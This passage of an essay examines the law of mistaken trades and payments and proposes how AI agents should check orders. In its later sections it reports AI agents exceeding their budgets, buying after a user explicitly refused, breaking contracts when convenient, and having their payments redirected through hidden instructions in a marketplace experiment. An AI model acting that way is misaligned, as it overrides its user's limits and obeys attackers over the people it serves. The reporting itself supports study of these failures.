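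The law of mistake would probably also have held Knight to its trades with those people. It might have treated a trader differently if he recognised a runaway program and deliberately sold to it, but under the exchange's rule he kept his profit too. CMS's *SEC* (2012) quotes Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, as saying that clear rules on which trades to cancel had given "the marketplace certainty". Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reports that she later said the SEC had no concrete plan to change them.

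Knight had a chance to prevent the loss. Before the market opened, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails about the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them.

### 711 warnings at Citigroup

A mistake at Citigroup's London business lets us compare warnings and hard limits more directly, because the same order triggered both. On 2 May 2022, a trader who wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) traces the order through the firm's systems.

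| What happened to the order | Value |
| --- | --- |
| The trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| The trader entered | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order-entry system stopped | $248 billion |
| The execution system rejected on arrival | $7 billion |
| The execution system suspended during trading | $163 billion |
| Citigroup sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

The order-entry system showed 711 warnings in one pop-up window, with only the first 18 lines visible. Some were hard blocks, which nobody on the desk could override. The others were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all with a single click, without scrolling down. A final confirmation box then showed the value of what remained as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

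The trader did check the basket's value, but a price feed was down, so the system multiplied 58 million units by a default price of minus one. The screen showed -58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. The missing data also disabled the most useful warning. A soft block for the whole basket did go off, but its message was only that the system could not find the value.

The execution system was designed to sell the shares gradually over the day, which limited the damage. The trader noticed an unexpected position 11 minutes after the order went in and cancelled the order about three minutes later. By then an index of European shares had fallen by just over 4%, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

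The monitoring staff did no better than the trader. The execution system produced 284 alerts about large orders, and the desk responsible did not pass them on. A second team's software filtered out all but eight. That team emailed the desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

The FCA found that the pop-up was badly designed and that the most important hard block was missing. Citigroup's New York desk had used a limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the firm had not introduced it in London. The FCA concluded that none of the shares would have gone on sale if that limit had been in place. It fined the firm £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined it a further £33.9 million, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024).

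One incident cannot establish how often people ignore warnings, and this trader had an unusually misleading screen. Still, the soft warnings stopped nothing, while the hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket despite being set very high. The limit was $2 billion per stock, about 12,000 times the average order in the intended basket, which contained 349 stocks at about $166,000 each. Citigroup later cut the limit to $250 million, still about 1,500 times that average. A desk that also handles much larger baskets needs a limit well above its ordinary orders, but one set for the largest order it could ever want will miss most errors in the ordinary ones.

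An AI agent could read all 711 warnings in a moment, which removes one reason why the trader missed the error. But it could still repeat the trader's other mistake by comparing the order with a figure from a broken price feed and concluding that the warnings are false alarms. A hard limit outside the agent's control applies however the agent interprets the warnings. The limit should use different data from the agent, or a single failed feed can disable both.

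### Price bands for markets of AI agents

A marketplace where AI agents trade with each other could adopt such rules without waiting for a regulator. Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026) explains that some private trading venues introduced 20% price bands on their own initiative when they began to offer overnight trading in American shares, and that the exchanges later copied the percentage. The marketplace would have to put the rules in the contract that every user accepts, because the platform in *Quoine* reversed trades without such a term and lost the case.

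Price bands would solve the problem of the wholesaler whose AI agent quoted £4 for bearings that normally cost £40. Suppose the two firms trade on a marketplace that rejects any price more than 30% away from the median of the last 50 sales. The wholesaler's agent would get an error message. Because no contract would form, no one would have to decide whether a factory manager would have known the price was a mistake if she had been awake.

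This works for bearings because they are standard goods that sell often. A used Jaguar or a sponsorship at Davos has no comparable reference price, so the parties would still need the law of mistake. Even with standard goods, a marketplace with three sales a week might base its reference price partly on a mistaken sale.

Price bands would also miss many of the worst errors. Mizuho's clerk mistyped the quantity as well as the price, Knight's software bought and sold too many shares, and Citigroup's trader entered too large a basket. A café that orders 2,000 kilograms of flour instead of 20 may be paying the right price per kilogram. The marketplace would need a separate limit on quantity, based on the buyer's past orders or the seller's stock. The Tokyo exchange could have rejected Mizuho's order by comparing it with the number of J-Com shares in existence.

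Bands can block useful trades when prices change for good reason. If bird flu doubles the price of eggs overnight, a 30% band blocks sales between farmers and shops. Nasdaq accepts in its letter that overnight bands may hold back some genuine price changes, and the exchanges expect to replace them with bands that move when orders stay at the edge of the band. A moving band would let egg prices rise in steps, but it would also follow a shared mistake if many AI agents ran on the same model and misread the same news. In large events, stock exchanges can use a reference price from before the trouble began, and a marketplace could reserve the same power.

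Fixed thresholds also make it easier to exploit mistakes that fall just short of them. If the marketplace cancels sales at 30% below the usual price, an AI agent can leave standing bids at 29% below for thousands of products and wait for errors. Under English law, a court could take that plan as evidence that the agent's user was snapping up mistakes, but a test based only on price would protect the purchases. Traders could also manipulate the test. One commenter warned the SEC in 2010 that a trader could push one more stock into an event to raise the threshold from 10% to 30%.

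One answer would be to let the sales stand but allow the mistaken party to claim money from a counterparty that had set out to profit from errors. Everyone else could then rely on the trades, and only the two parties would argue about what the counterparty knew. Such a claim would be worth bringing only for large sums, because the evidence would have to come from the counterparty's instructions and logs. For small sums, certainty probably matters more than a fair result in every case.

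The marketplace would take on some risk by offering a way to cancel orders, because users will depend on it. The Tokyo exchange had to pay when its system failed. A marketplace that earns a commission on each sale also has a reason to let doubtful sales stand. Published percentages and a short deadline would limit its ability to favour itself. They would also make the power to cancel easier to defend as fair to consumers than Paddy Power's clauses were, provided both buyers and sellers could benefit from it.

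The cancellation deadline should depend on what is sold. Thirty minutes is reasonable for shares, because the parties do not exchange them for money until the next business day. The marketplace could let an order for bearings be cancelled until the seller dispatches them. A buyer can receive and spend a gift card within seconds, so the marketplace has to reject a mistaken order for one before the sale.

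## A loan repaid by accident: getting back a mistaken payment

If an AI agent pays the same invoice twice, the question is whether the supplier may keep the second payment. The supplier's contract is valid and the first payment was right, so there is no contract to cancel or correct.

A supplier that receives the same payment twice usually may not keep the second one. Under the law of restitution, which covers the return of money that a recipient has no right to keep, someone who pays because of a mistake of fact can normally get the money back. In New York this is true "however negligent" the payer was, according to an old case quoted by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022). The recipient's innocence is no defence by itself. This is much more generous to the mistaken party than the English rule on mistaken contracts, which protects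 an innocent buyer who is counting on his bargain. The supplier has given nothing for the second payment, so returning it leaves the supplier no worse off.

Restitution does not help a user who paid under a valid contract. If the egg order bound Geoffrey Fowler, the shop had a right to the price, and he would have to escape the contract before he could recover the money.

The main defence is change of position. It protects a recipient who, because of the payment, did something in good faith that would make full repayment unjust. Suppose an AI agent pays a caterer's £5,000 bill twice. The caterer thinks she has had a good month and gives her staff £2,000 in bonuses that she would not otherwise have paid. An English court would probably let her deduct the bonuses and return £3,000. If she had spent the £2,000 on rent, she would owe the full £5,000, because she had to pay the rent anyway. She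 would also owe the full amount if she paid the bonuses after learning of the mistake, so the payer should tell her quickly.

### Citibank and Revlon

In 2016 the cosmetics company Revlon borrowed $1.8 billion, repayable in September 2023. Citibank collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 it meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest, but also sent them $894 million of its own money, the full amount Revlon still owed.

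One group of lenders was exchanging its share of the loan for a share in a new one, and Revlon had decided to pay every lender interest up to the date of the exchange. The easiest way to do this in Citibank's software, Flexcube, was to enter the whole loan as repaid and direct the principal to an internal "wash account", so that it never left the bank. Staff had to enter that account in three fields, called "front", "fund" and "principal", but the employee who set up the payment filled in only "principal".

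Citibank required two more people to approve the payment, but both also believed that one field was enough. When one of them released it, he saw a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it did not include the amount. He expected the interest to go out, so he clicked "yes" to continue.

A rule against paying out more than Citibank had received from Revlon would have stopped the transfer, because Revlon had sent only enough to cover the interest. Adding a fourth person who held the same false belief would not have helped.

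Citibank found the error the next morning and began asking for the money back that afternoon. Investment managers acting for about two hundred lenders returned some $385 million. Ten others, acting for 126 lenders, refused to return about $500 million. They had a strong reason to keep it, because the loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. Investors thought Revlon might never repay it, so the lenders could have sold their $500 million share for only $100 million to $150 million.

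### When a creditor may keep the money

The ten managers relied on an exception called "discharge for value". As the American Law Institute stated it in 1937, a creditor can keep a third party's mistaken payment of a debt if the creditor made no misrepresentation and had no notice of the mistake.

New York's highest court adopted this rule in *Banque Worms v BankAmerica* (1991). Spedley, a company that owed money to Banque Worms, told its own bank to repay the debt, then cancelled the payment. The bank overlooked the cancellation and sent nearly $2 million. The court let Banque Worms keep the money because Spedley owed it and Banque Worms knew nothing of the mistake. The judges also wanted wire transfers to be final, so that businesses could rely on them.

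In February 2021 the trial judge, Jesse Furman, applied the same rule to Revlon's lenders. The payments had matched to the penny what Revlon owed each lender. He thought it reasonable to assume that Revlon had repaid the loan on purpose, and thought it much less likely that one of the world's most sophisticated banks had made an unprecedented error of nearly $1 billion.

The Second Circuit reversed his decision in September 2022, for two reasons. One was that the debt was not yet due. Banque Worms had already demanded repayment of a loan that was due, whereas Revlon's lenders had no right to their principal for another three years. Returning the money would leave them with what their contract gave them, while keeping it would give them a large windfall. In a separate opinion agreeing with the result, Judge Park wrote that nobody may keep a mistaken payment "unless you're entitled to it anyway"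 (quoted by the law firm Herrick).

The other reason was that the lenders had notice of the mistake. Under New York's test of "inquiry notice", a recipient who knows enough to make a prudent person ask questions counts as knowing whatever the answers would have been. A mistake need not be probable, but it must be more than a bare possibility. The judges found four warning signs:

- The loan agreement required notice of an early repayment, and the lenders had received none.
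- The managers believed that Revlon was insolvent, by as much as $1.71 billion.
- Revlon could have bought back much of the debt for far less than its full value.
- Only four days earlier, Revlon had made an elaborate offer to other creditors in order to avoid having to repay this loan early.

A prudent investor would therefore have called Citibank. Some managers had checked that the payments matched the debt, but the match did not explain how an insolvent company had found the money or why nobody had announced the repayment.

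The lenders had nothing to gain by calling to ask whether the payment was a mistake, because if it was, they would only have got the bad news sooner. The judges therefore imagined an investor who stood to lose something if the payment proved mistaken and could avoid the loss by asking. This assumption is artificial, but without it the test would hardly ever apply to people who profit from not knowing.

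The same test would work well for payments that only software sees, because courts would judge recipients by the information available to them, whatever they actually thought. Six of the ten managers did not know that the principal had arrived until Citibank asked for it back, and the judges treated them like the other four. If a firm's AI agent records an unexpected $90,000 overnight, a court could ask what the firm's contracts and invoices would have suggested to a prudent person. It would not have to decide what the software believed or examine what its programmer knew, as the court did in *Quoine*. Deciding what information was "available" would be hard, since an AI agent may be able to search every email the firm has received.

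Judge Leval, who wrote the main opinion, added his own doubt about whether discharge for value could apply at all to a payer who never meant to pay anybody's debt. Spedley's bank had meant to repay Banque Worms and was wrong only about whether Spedley still wanted it to, whereas Citibank had meant to keep the principal inside the bank. If Leval is right, a creditor would have to return an accidental payment even when the debt was due. His distinction would not cover every software error, because an AI agent that picks the wrong payee from a list has still made a payment on purpose.

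Citibank also benefited from acting fast. It began suing within a week, and the trial court promptly barred the managers from disposing of the money. The appeal court imposed a similar ban when it sent the case back, so the money was still there to recover.

### If the payment order itself is wrong

Citibank itself made the mistake, and the money was its own. When a customer sends its bank a mistaken order, the law also has to decide which of them bears the loss while someone pursues the recipient. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that every state has adopted, sets the rule for most American business transfers. It does not cover card payments, for which consumers have separate rights to dispute a charge.

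A customer who sends a mistaken order must generally pay for it. Section 4A-205 makes an exception if the customer and the bank had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. The exception covers orders that name the wrong recipient, state too large an amount or repeat an earlier order by mistake. The customer must prove that it followed the procedure and that the bank would have detected the error if the bank had also followed it. Section 4A-303 covers errors the bank makes in carrying out a correct order.

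Suppose a firm owes a supplier $9,000, but the supplier receives $90,000.

| What happened | The firm owes its bank | Who must recover $81,000 from the supplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The firm's AI agent ordered $90,000, and there was no agreed error check | $90,000 | The firm |
| The agent ordered $90,000, and the bank skipped an agreed check that would have caught the error | $9,000 | The bank |
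| The agent ordered $90,000 and did not follow the agreed procedure | $90,000 | The firm |
| The agent ordered $9,000, and the bank sent $90,000 | $9,000 | The bank |

The second row resembles UETA's rule on security procedures. But once the bank tells the firm that the payment has gone out, the firm must take ordinary care to spot the error and report it within a reasonable time, which cannot exceed 90 days. If it reports late, it owes the bank any loss the delay caused.

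An AI agent could make the exception hard to use. Suppose the bank has agreed to ask for confirmation of any payment above $50,000, and the firm has those requests sent to the agent that placed the order. The agent misreads an invoice as $90,000, and the bank pays without asking. The agent would probably have confirmed that figure, so the firm could not prove that the check would have caught the error, and it would owe the full amount. The firm would be in a stronger position if the requests went to an employee or to separate software that reads the invoice afresh.

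Article 4A leaves the claim against the supplier to the law of restitution, so the bank in the second row could face the same defence that Citibank did. If the firm had $81,000 of other overdue invoices, and the supplier reasonably believed the large payment settled them all, the supplier might be able to keep it.

### Bitcoin instead of won

In February 2026 Bithumb, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, made a much larger error in a promotion. It meant to share 620,000 won, a little over $400, among 249 customers, according to Financial News' *Bithumb Sprayed 620,000 'Ghost Coins' with a Single Click* (2026). Someone entered the unit as bitcoin, and Bithumb credited them with about 620,000 bitcoins, worth more than 60 trillion won (roughly $40 billion). Citigroup's trader made a similar mistake in 2022, confusing a number of units with a sum of money.

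Bithumb owned far less bitcoin than that, between 40,000 and 50,000 according to Financial News (2026). The credits were only entries in the exchange's own accounts, and nobody had to approve them a second time, as critics noted in The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades*.

The same arrangement made the error easy to reverse, because most of these coins had never moved on the blockchain, the public ledger that records who holds each coin. A transfer on the blockchain cannot normally be undone without the recipient's help. Bithumb credited the coins at about 7 pm and halted trading and withdrawals on the affected accounts at 7.40 pm, according to Report's *South Korea's Bithumb mistakenly sends 620,000 bitcoins to users* (2026). It recovered 618,212 bitcoins, or 99.7%, the same day.

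Customers had already sold the other 1,788. Bithumb made up the shortfall from its own assets, so it did not have to take coins back from buyers who knew nothing about the error. It then tried to recover the money from the sellers. Most agreed to return it, but some said they had no duty to, according to The Block's *Bithumb turns to legal action to recover lost bitcoin* (2026). In March Bithumb sued four of them for unjust enrichment, the Korean equivalent of a claim for restitution.

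박 (2026) reports in *빗썸 5억원 손배소 내년 1월 속행⋯오지급 반환소송도 마지막 1심 선고* that Bithumb had won three of those cases by late November, and that all three judgments were final. Together they were worth about 214 million won. The fourth claim, for about 430 million won, makes up two-thirds of the money Bithumb sued for. It is due for judgment on 19 January 2027, nearly a year after the error.

Lawyers quoted in *빗썸 '비트코인 오지급' 1심 승소...법조계 "가상자산, 부당이득 반환 대상 재확인* (홍, 2026) had expected the exchange to win because Korean courts had already recognised that cryptocurrency has economic value. The recipients could hardly claim good faith, because the promotion's top prize was 50,000 won and a customer credited with 2,000 bitcoins appeared to have received almost 200 billion won.

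The side effects cost Bithumb more than the unreturned money. The sales briefly pushed down the price of bitcoin, and the exchange offered customers 110% of what they had lost by selling. It reimbursed users about 2.5 billion won (Lee, 2026, *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*), almost four times the total of the four lawsuits.

Recipients can also become liable by waiting too long to return an asset whose price is falling. 박 mentions a 2024 judgment against the operator of Upbit, another Korean exchange, which was slow to return Luna tokens it had received by mistake. The tokens' price collapsed in the meantime, and the operator had to pay the user about 147 million won.

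### Lobstar Wilde's tip

Later that month an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger all its holdings of one cryptocurrency. Its creator, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had given it an X account and $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL to trade with, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply. It began sending small amounts, often with an insult, to people who asked for help.

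One user wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment. The agent tried to send the user tokens worth a little over $300, but sent about 53 million of them, with a market value of about $441,000. The user sold them within about fifteen minutes and reportedly received only about $40,000, probably because such a large sale drove the price down.

Pash traced the error to a crash. After he restarted the agent, it still had its notes and its habit of buying tokens to give away, but it had lost the conversation showing that it already held some 52 million. It bought a small amount, checked its balance and mistook the whole balance for the new purchase. ForkLog reports another theory from a user on X, that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and misread a number by a factor of a thousand. Pash's version is more credible because he could examine the agent's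 files.

The difference between misreading a number and forgetting a balance could matter in a contract case, since an English court might treat the first as a mistake about a term and the second as a mistaken reason. It should matter less for a gift, which English courts can undo if the giver made a serious enough mistake. A false belief about how much one owns can qualify. If an AI agent is only a tool, the mistake would have to be Pash's, and he did not know about this payment at all. He could say he never meant one tip to empty the wallet, but he had chosen to give the agent broad freedom and few restrictions.

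The stranger received about 1,400 times what the agent had tried to send, which would make a prudent person ask questions. His best argument is that the agent was already giving money to strangers as a kind of performance, and some traders wondered whether this transfer was a publicity stunt. The agent soon announced that it had made a mistake, which clearly warned anyone who still held the tokens. But it said it had meant to send $4, when the request was for 4 SOL, so the announcement is poor evidence of the amount it had intended.

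The amount the stranger would owe is also unclear. The tokens were worth $441,000 on paper when he received them and almost $550,000 a few days later, but he sold them for only $40,000. The Korean courts ordered Bithumb's customers to return what they had made from their sales, and under that approach Pash could claim about $40,000. A court that thought the stranger had acted in bad faith might award more.

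SolanaFloor does not mention any repayment. But the agent's wallet was back above $300,000 within days, because the publicity increased trading in the token and the agent earned fees on each trade. An ordinary user whose AI agent sends money to the wrong person cannot expect to recover the loss this way.

### A claim against a stranger

The blockchain is public, so Pash could see where the tokens had gone, but it identifies their holder only by an address. He would need the holder's name to sue. He could ask a court to order X to disclose what it knows about the account, or to order an exchange to do the same if the stranger had used one that checks its customers' identities. If the man lived abroad, Pash might need a second court to enforce the judgment.

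Suppose he has a one in four chance of identifying the man, a four in five chance of then winning, and an even chance of then collecting the money. His claim for $40,000 is worth $4,000 on average, which legal fees would probably exceed. Bithumb avoided these problems with most of its customers because it could change their balances itself.

A sender who knows who received a mistaken payment may still be unable to recover all of it. In 2021 Crypto.com, another exchange, accidentally sent about A$10 million to a customer in Melbourne. By the time the case reached court, A$1.35 million had gone into a house that belonged to the customer's sister in Malaysia, according to Fortune (2022). Attempts to freeze the accounts had failed. The Supreme Court of Victoria gave Crypto.com an uncontested judgment and allowed it to force a sale of the house, but the sale could recover only a fraction of the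 A$10 million.

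## What an AI agent should do when an instruction or offer looks mistaken

Recovering a mistaken payment can take years, and whether a mistaken contract is binding can depend on the country. An AI agent can avoid many of these disputes by checking an order before placing it. The cases suggest a procedure for three situations.

| Situation | Act without asking | Ask first | Refuse or notify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
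| The user's instruction looks wrong | The instruction is only unwise, or a mistake would be cheap to undo | The user may not have meant it, and a mistake would be costly | Hold the order if the user does not answer |
| The counterparty's offer looks wrong | A sale, a defect or something similar explains the price | Nothing explains the price | Refuse to accept an offer that is clearly a slip |
| The agent's completed order was wrong | Cancel the order if that is free | Ask the user before offering compensation | Notify the user and the counterparty at once |

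### An instruction the user may not have meant

The best evidence of a slip is a conflict between the instruction and something else the user has provided. An AI agent can compare the quantity with earlier orders, the total with the budget and the date with the calendar. It should also look for contradictions within the instruction, such as "two chairs, one for each of the four offices".

An agent should ask the user to confirm an instruction when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the user did not mean the instruction, *L* is the loss if the agent carries it out anyway, and *c* is the burden of interrupting the user.

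Suppose a café owner who buys 20 kilograms of flour a week types "2000". She would lose £1,500 on flour she cannot use, while answering a question would take 50p worth of her time. If there is a 95% chance that she made a slip, the expected loss is £1,425, so the agent should ask. If she types "25" instead, the chance of a slip might be 5% and the loss £5. The expected loss is then 25p, so the agent should place the order without asking. Free cancellation also lowers the potential loss, because the agent can order now and ask later.

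If the owner does not answer and needs flour by morning, the agent can order the usual 20 kilograms, since she needs at least that much whichever figure she meant, and leave the rest until she replies. This also fits the sugar case, where the agents could act on a reasonable reading because they had no practical way to ask.

The formula is for slips, and an agent should not use it to overrule a choice it thinks foolish. *Philipp* suggests that an agent should make a risky but lawful purchase once the user has confirmed it.

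### A laptop at $12 and at $840

Suppose a user asks her AI agent to buy a laptop that normally costs $1,200, and a shop lists it at $12. The agent should first check that it has read the listing correctly, since $12 might be a monthly instalment or the price of a laptop sleeve. Next it should compare prices at unrelated shops, because related websites can repeat the same error, as they did when one upload put the S$66 printers on several of them. Then it should look for a reason the shop might charge $12 on purpose, such as serious damage or a promotion limited to one per customer.

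If the agent finds none, it should not place the order. Once it tells the user about the error, she knows as much as the printer buyers did and could not enforce the sale in England or Singapore. A provider could not avoid this result in Singapore by building an agent that never checks, because deliberate ignorance would not protect the user there.

The agent can write to the shop: "You list this laptop at $12, but it sells elsewhere for about $1,200. Is $12 correct?" If an employee with authority over prices says yes, the user can buy the laptop safely. A yes from the shop's chatbot is much weaker evidence, because it may not show that anyone at the shop meant the price.

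At $840 the discount is 30%, and the shop may be clearing last year's stock. The agent should buy one laptop without asking. If the price is an error, the user is in the same position as the innocent coffee roaster, and a $360 loss would probably be too small to release an American shop from the contract.

A question could be worthwhile even at $840 if the shop had quoted her $1,200 by email that morning, or if she wanted fifty laptops. On an order of fifty, the shop would receive $18,000 less than usual and would have good reason to try to cancel the sale. It is better for her to learn that before she cancels her other supplier.

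### An order that has already gone out

After each order, the agent should compare the shop's confirmation and the amount charged with the user's instruction. It should repeat this check after a crash. The AI agent Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens after a crash in which it lost the record of what it owned.

Suppose the user wanted one laptop at $840 and the agent ordered ten, making the order $7,560 too large. The agent should stop placing orders and check whether the shop has accepted this one. OpenAI's agents can now pay with a stored card for some American subscribers, and according to OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026), approval alone does not confirm an order. If the shop's terms say that the contract forms when the goods are dispatched, the agent may still be able to cancel without charge.

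Otherwise it should tell the shop and the user immediately, since almost every rule that might help her requires prompt action. The laptops should stay in their boxes, because she could lose any right to cancel if she uses or resells them.

The message to the shop should stick to facts: "We ordered ten laptops, but our customer asked for one. Please hold the shipment." The shop had little reason to notice the error, so the user may not have a right to cancel, and the agent should not claim one. The user should decide whether to offer a restocking fee.

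The agent should treat an error in the user's favour the same way. If the shop refunds her twice, the agent should tell her and set the second refund aside, because she will probably have to return it.

### May the agent accept a known mistake?

The hardest question is whether the agent should order the $12 laptop anyway because that would serve its user. Agency law seems to support this. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a principal sends a legal agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. If he finds them for $9,000, the duty of loyalty requires him to pass on the saving. An AI agent that ignores a $12 laptop might seem to have cost its user $1,188. The shop set the price and could have checked it, and it can still refuse the order. Placing the order is not normally a crime, and some sellers honour their mistakes, as Cathay Pacific did.

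The law also lets buyers withhold much of what they know. *Laidlaw v Organ*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1817, began in New Orleans, where a British blockade had depressed the price of tobacco. In February 1815, Hector Organ learned that Britain and the United States had made peace, and he bought tobacco for about $7,500 before the news was public. The seller's representative had asked whether there was any news that might raise the price, and there is no record that Organ answered. The price soon rose by 30% to 50%, so he stood to gain roughly $2,300 to $3,800.

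Chief Justice Marshall held that Organ had no duty to volunteer the news, because both sides could have found it out. But neither side was allowed to say or do anything to mislead the other. The Court ordered a new trial so that a jury could decide whether Organ had misled the other side.

*Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts* (Anthony Kronman, 1978) proposes a reason for letting buyers keep some information to themselves. It distinguishes information that people gain by deliberate effort from information they come across by chance. A company might pay for a geological survey and find minerals under a farm. If it had to tell the farmer before buying the land, it would have no reason to pay for surveys, and the minerals might stay undiscovered. But requiring a businessman to disclose a valuable secret he overheard on a bus would not discourage anyone from looking for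 information, because he spent nothing to get it.

Kronman used the distinction to explain why courts often release a contractor who submits a mistaken bid. The customer usually notices the error while comparing bids it had to read anyway. An agent that comes across a $12 laptop while comparing prices likewise notices the error during work it was already doing.

The distinction also protects real bargains. Suppose an AI agent studies thousands of repair records and finds that the $840 laptop lasts twice as long as its rivals. The shop meant to charge $840 but doesn't know how durable the laptop is. The agent can buy it without explaining why, and its research helps durable laptops reach people who value them. If the shop asks the agent whether it knows of any reason to charge more, the agent should decline to answer rather than falsely say no.

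*Laidlaw* itself fits Kronman's argument awkwardly, because rewarding Organ did little to encourage useful research. He got his news through a business associate, and the whole city had it within hours. Kronman answered that courts need rules for whole classes of information, and that merchants generally do spend money to learn about markets.

AI agents raise a bigger difficulty because a user could pay for software that scans a million listings for pricing slips. On a literal reading of Kronman, the user could keep the profits because the search took effort. But the shop already knows it wants $1,200, so the search produces no useful information about laptops, only a chance to take the shop's money. Later writers on law and economics, including Robert Cooter and Thomas Ulen, call such information redistributive rather than productive. If many people searched for slips, shops would also have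 to spend more to guard against them.

Distinguishing terms from reasons is a simpler way to reach the same answer. The shop didn't mean to charge $12, but it did mean to charge $840, though for a poor reason. An outsider can't always tell which kind of mistake was made, but the shop can find out, so the agent should still ask.

The agent can therefore be loyal to its user without ordering the $12 laptop. She has no claim to a bargain that the law would undo, and the agent can give her an honest chance of getting it by asking the shop whether the price is right. If she says "buy it anyway", the agent should still refuse to order as though the price were genuine. It could offer to send an order that points out the discrepancy and lets the shop decide. She can still place the order herself.

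### Asking too often

An agent that asks about everything is of little use. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* notes that repeated approval requests slow people down and that users sometimes tune them out. Citigroup's trader dismissed 711 warnings with a click.

A selective check need not produce many questions. Suppose 10 of a user's next 1,000 orders contain a serious slip, and a check catches nine of them but wrongly flags 2% of the correct orders. The user would get about 29 questions, nearly a third of them useful. At ten orders a week, that is one question every three or four weeks. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, the user would get more than 200 questions and would probably stop reading them.

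Agents can also improve how they ask for approval by doing it up front. Anthropic's coding agent has a mode in which it presents a whole plan for the user to edit and approve before it starts. A shopping agent could similarly agree with the user on a budget, acceptable brands and a maximum quantity, then ask only about orders outside those limits. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules for its always-on agents and a separate check before they act.

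The agent should state the conflict in its question. "You usually buy 20 kg. Did you mean 2,000 kg?" is much more likely to catch a slip than "Confirm order?"

An agent that is too cautious can also lose good deals. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested AI agents that negotiated for simulated users. One set of protective instructions made a model break fewer of its duties to the user, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%.

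### Users whose agents have scruples

A user whose agent asks about the $12 laptop will sometimes do worse than a neighbour whose agent simply buys it, because the shop may not notice the error or may decide that $1,188 is not worth a dispute. This drawback of the procedure is largest for things like gift cards that the shop delivers immediately.

But the same user will sometimes make the mistake herself, and she will lose if the other party's agent takes advantage of it. If every agent took advantage of errors, a user who made as many as she found would break even before paying for any disputes. If agents pointed errors out instead, she would avoid both the disputes and the occasional very large loss.

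Her agent also needs to be candid only about the shop's mistake, so it can still bargain hard and keep her budget secret. In Liu's benchmark, a simple rule-based negotiator got 70% of the available gain on average. When it added one sentence revealing the user's limit, it got nothing better than that limit.

That leaves the neighbour free to take advantage of other people's honesty, so good behaviour by one agent is not enough. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that AI agents broke contracts when convenient, and concluded that dependable compliance will need real institutional incentives. A rule that removes the profit from snapping up mistaken offers would leave the neighbour's agent with little to gain.

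### What AI agents do when they buy and sell

Several experiments have tested whether AI agents respect their users' limits. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over 50 products drawn from a set of electronics, vehicles and houses. Every model played both buyer and seller. The buyer had instructions to reject any deal over its budget, which ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost.

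AI buyers exceeded their budgets between 0.36% and 11.76% of the time, depending on the model. Only the worst of the nine models, Qwen2.5-7B, fits the figure of about 10% that Gilbert + Tobin gives for AI agents in general. Gilbert + Tobin's *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal* reports that this model never overspent on a high budget but did so about a fifth of the time on a low one. In one case, a buyer with $500 to spend on a phone paid $900.

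Some buyers with generous budgets paid more than the retail price, although their instructions stated that price. Often the buyer had revealed its budget when the seller asked, and the seller had then quoted a price to match. Under the procedure above, a quote higher than retail should prompt a question. The law of mistake would rarely help the user afterwards, because the agent meant to pay the price it agreed to. Sellers made the opposite error, agreeing to prices below their own cost up to 7.91% of the time.

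In Project Vend, a 2025 Anthropic experiment with real goods, the company's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It could have asked whether the customer meant $100 for one pack and, if so, made an honest profit. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

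Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude models bought and sold on behalf of 69 employees, each with $100 to spend. The models made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and no human approved any of them first. One employee ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which his agent would have prevented by checking with him before buying it.

In parallel runs, the company gave some participants a weaker model without telling them. In one run, the weaker model sold a broken bicycle for $38, while the stronger model got $65 for the same bicycle from the same buyer. Yet participants gave the two models' deals almost the same fairness ratings. This suggests that an agent should report the prices it compared, because users may not notice a bad deal from the result alone.

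Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025) simulated a market in which customers' AI agents bought meals and home improvements from businesses' agents. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so they would have been poor at noticing an unusual price. Microsoft also tried six kinds of manipulation, from fake credentials to hidden instructions. According to coverage quoted in ArnoldIT's *Smart Shopping* (2025), attackers redirected all of GPT-4o's payments, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted. An agent that believes whatever a seller tells it cannot check a price by asking the seller.

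Claude Sonnet 4 resisted manipulation but was not always careful about confirming purchases. *ShopSimulator* (2026) found that in nearly 80% of the model's errors at the point of purchase, it had bought without confirming the details or after the user had explicitly refused. This figure is a share of errors, so it does not show how often the model bought without permission.

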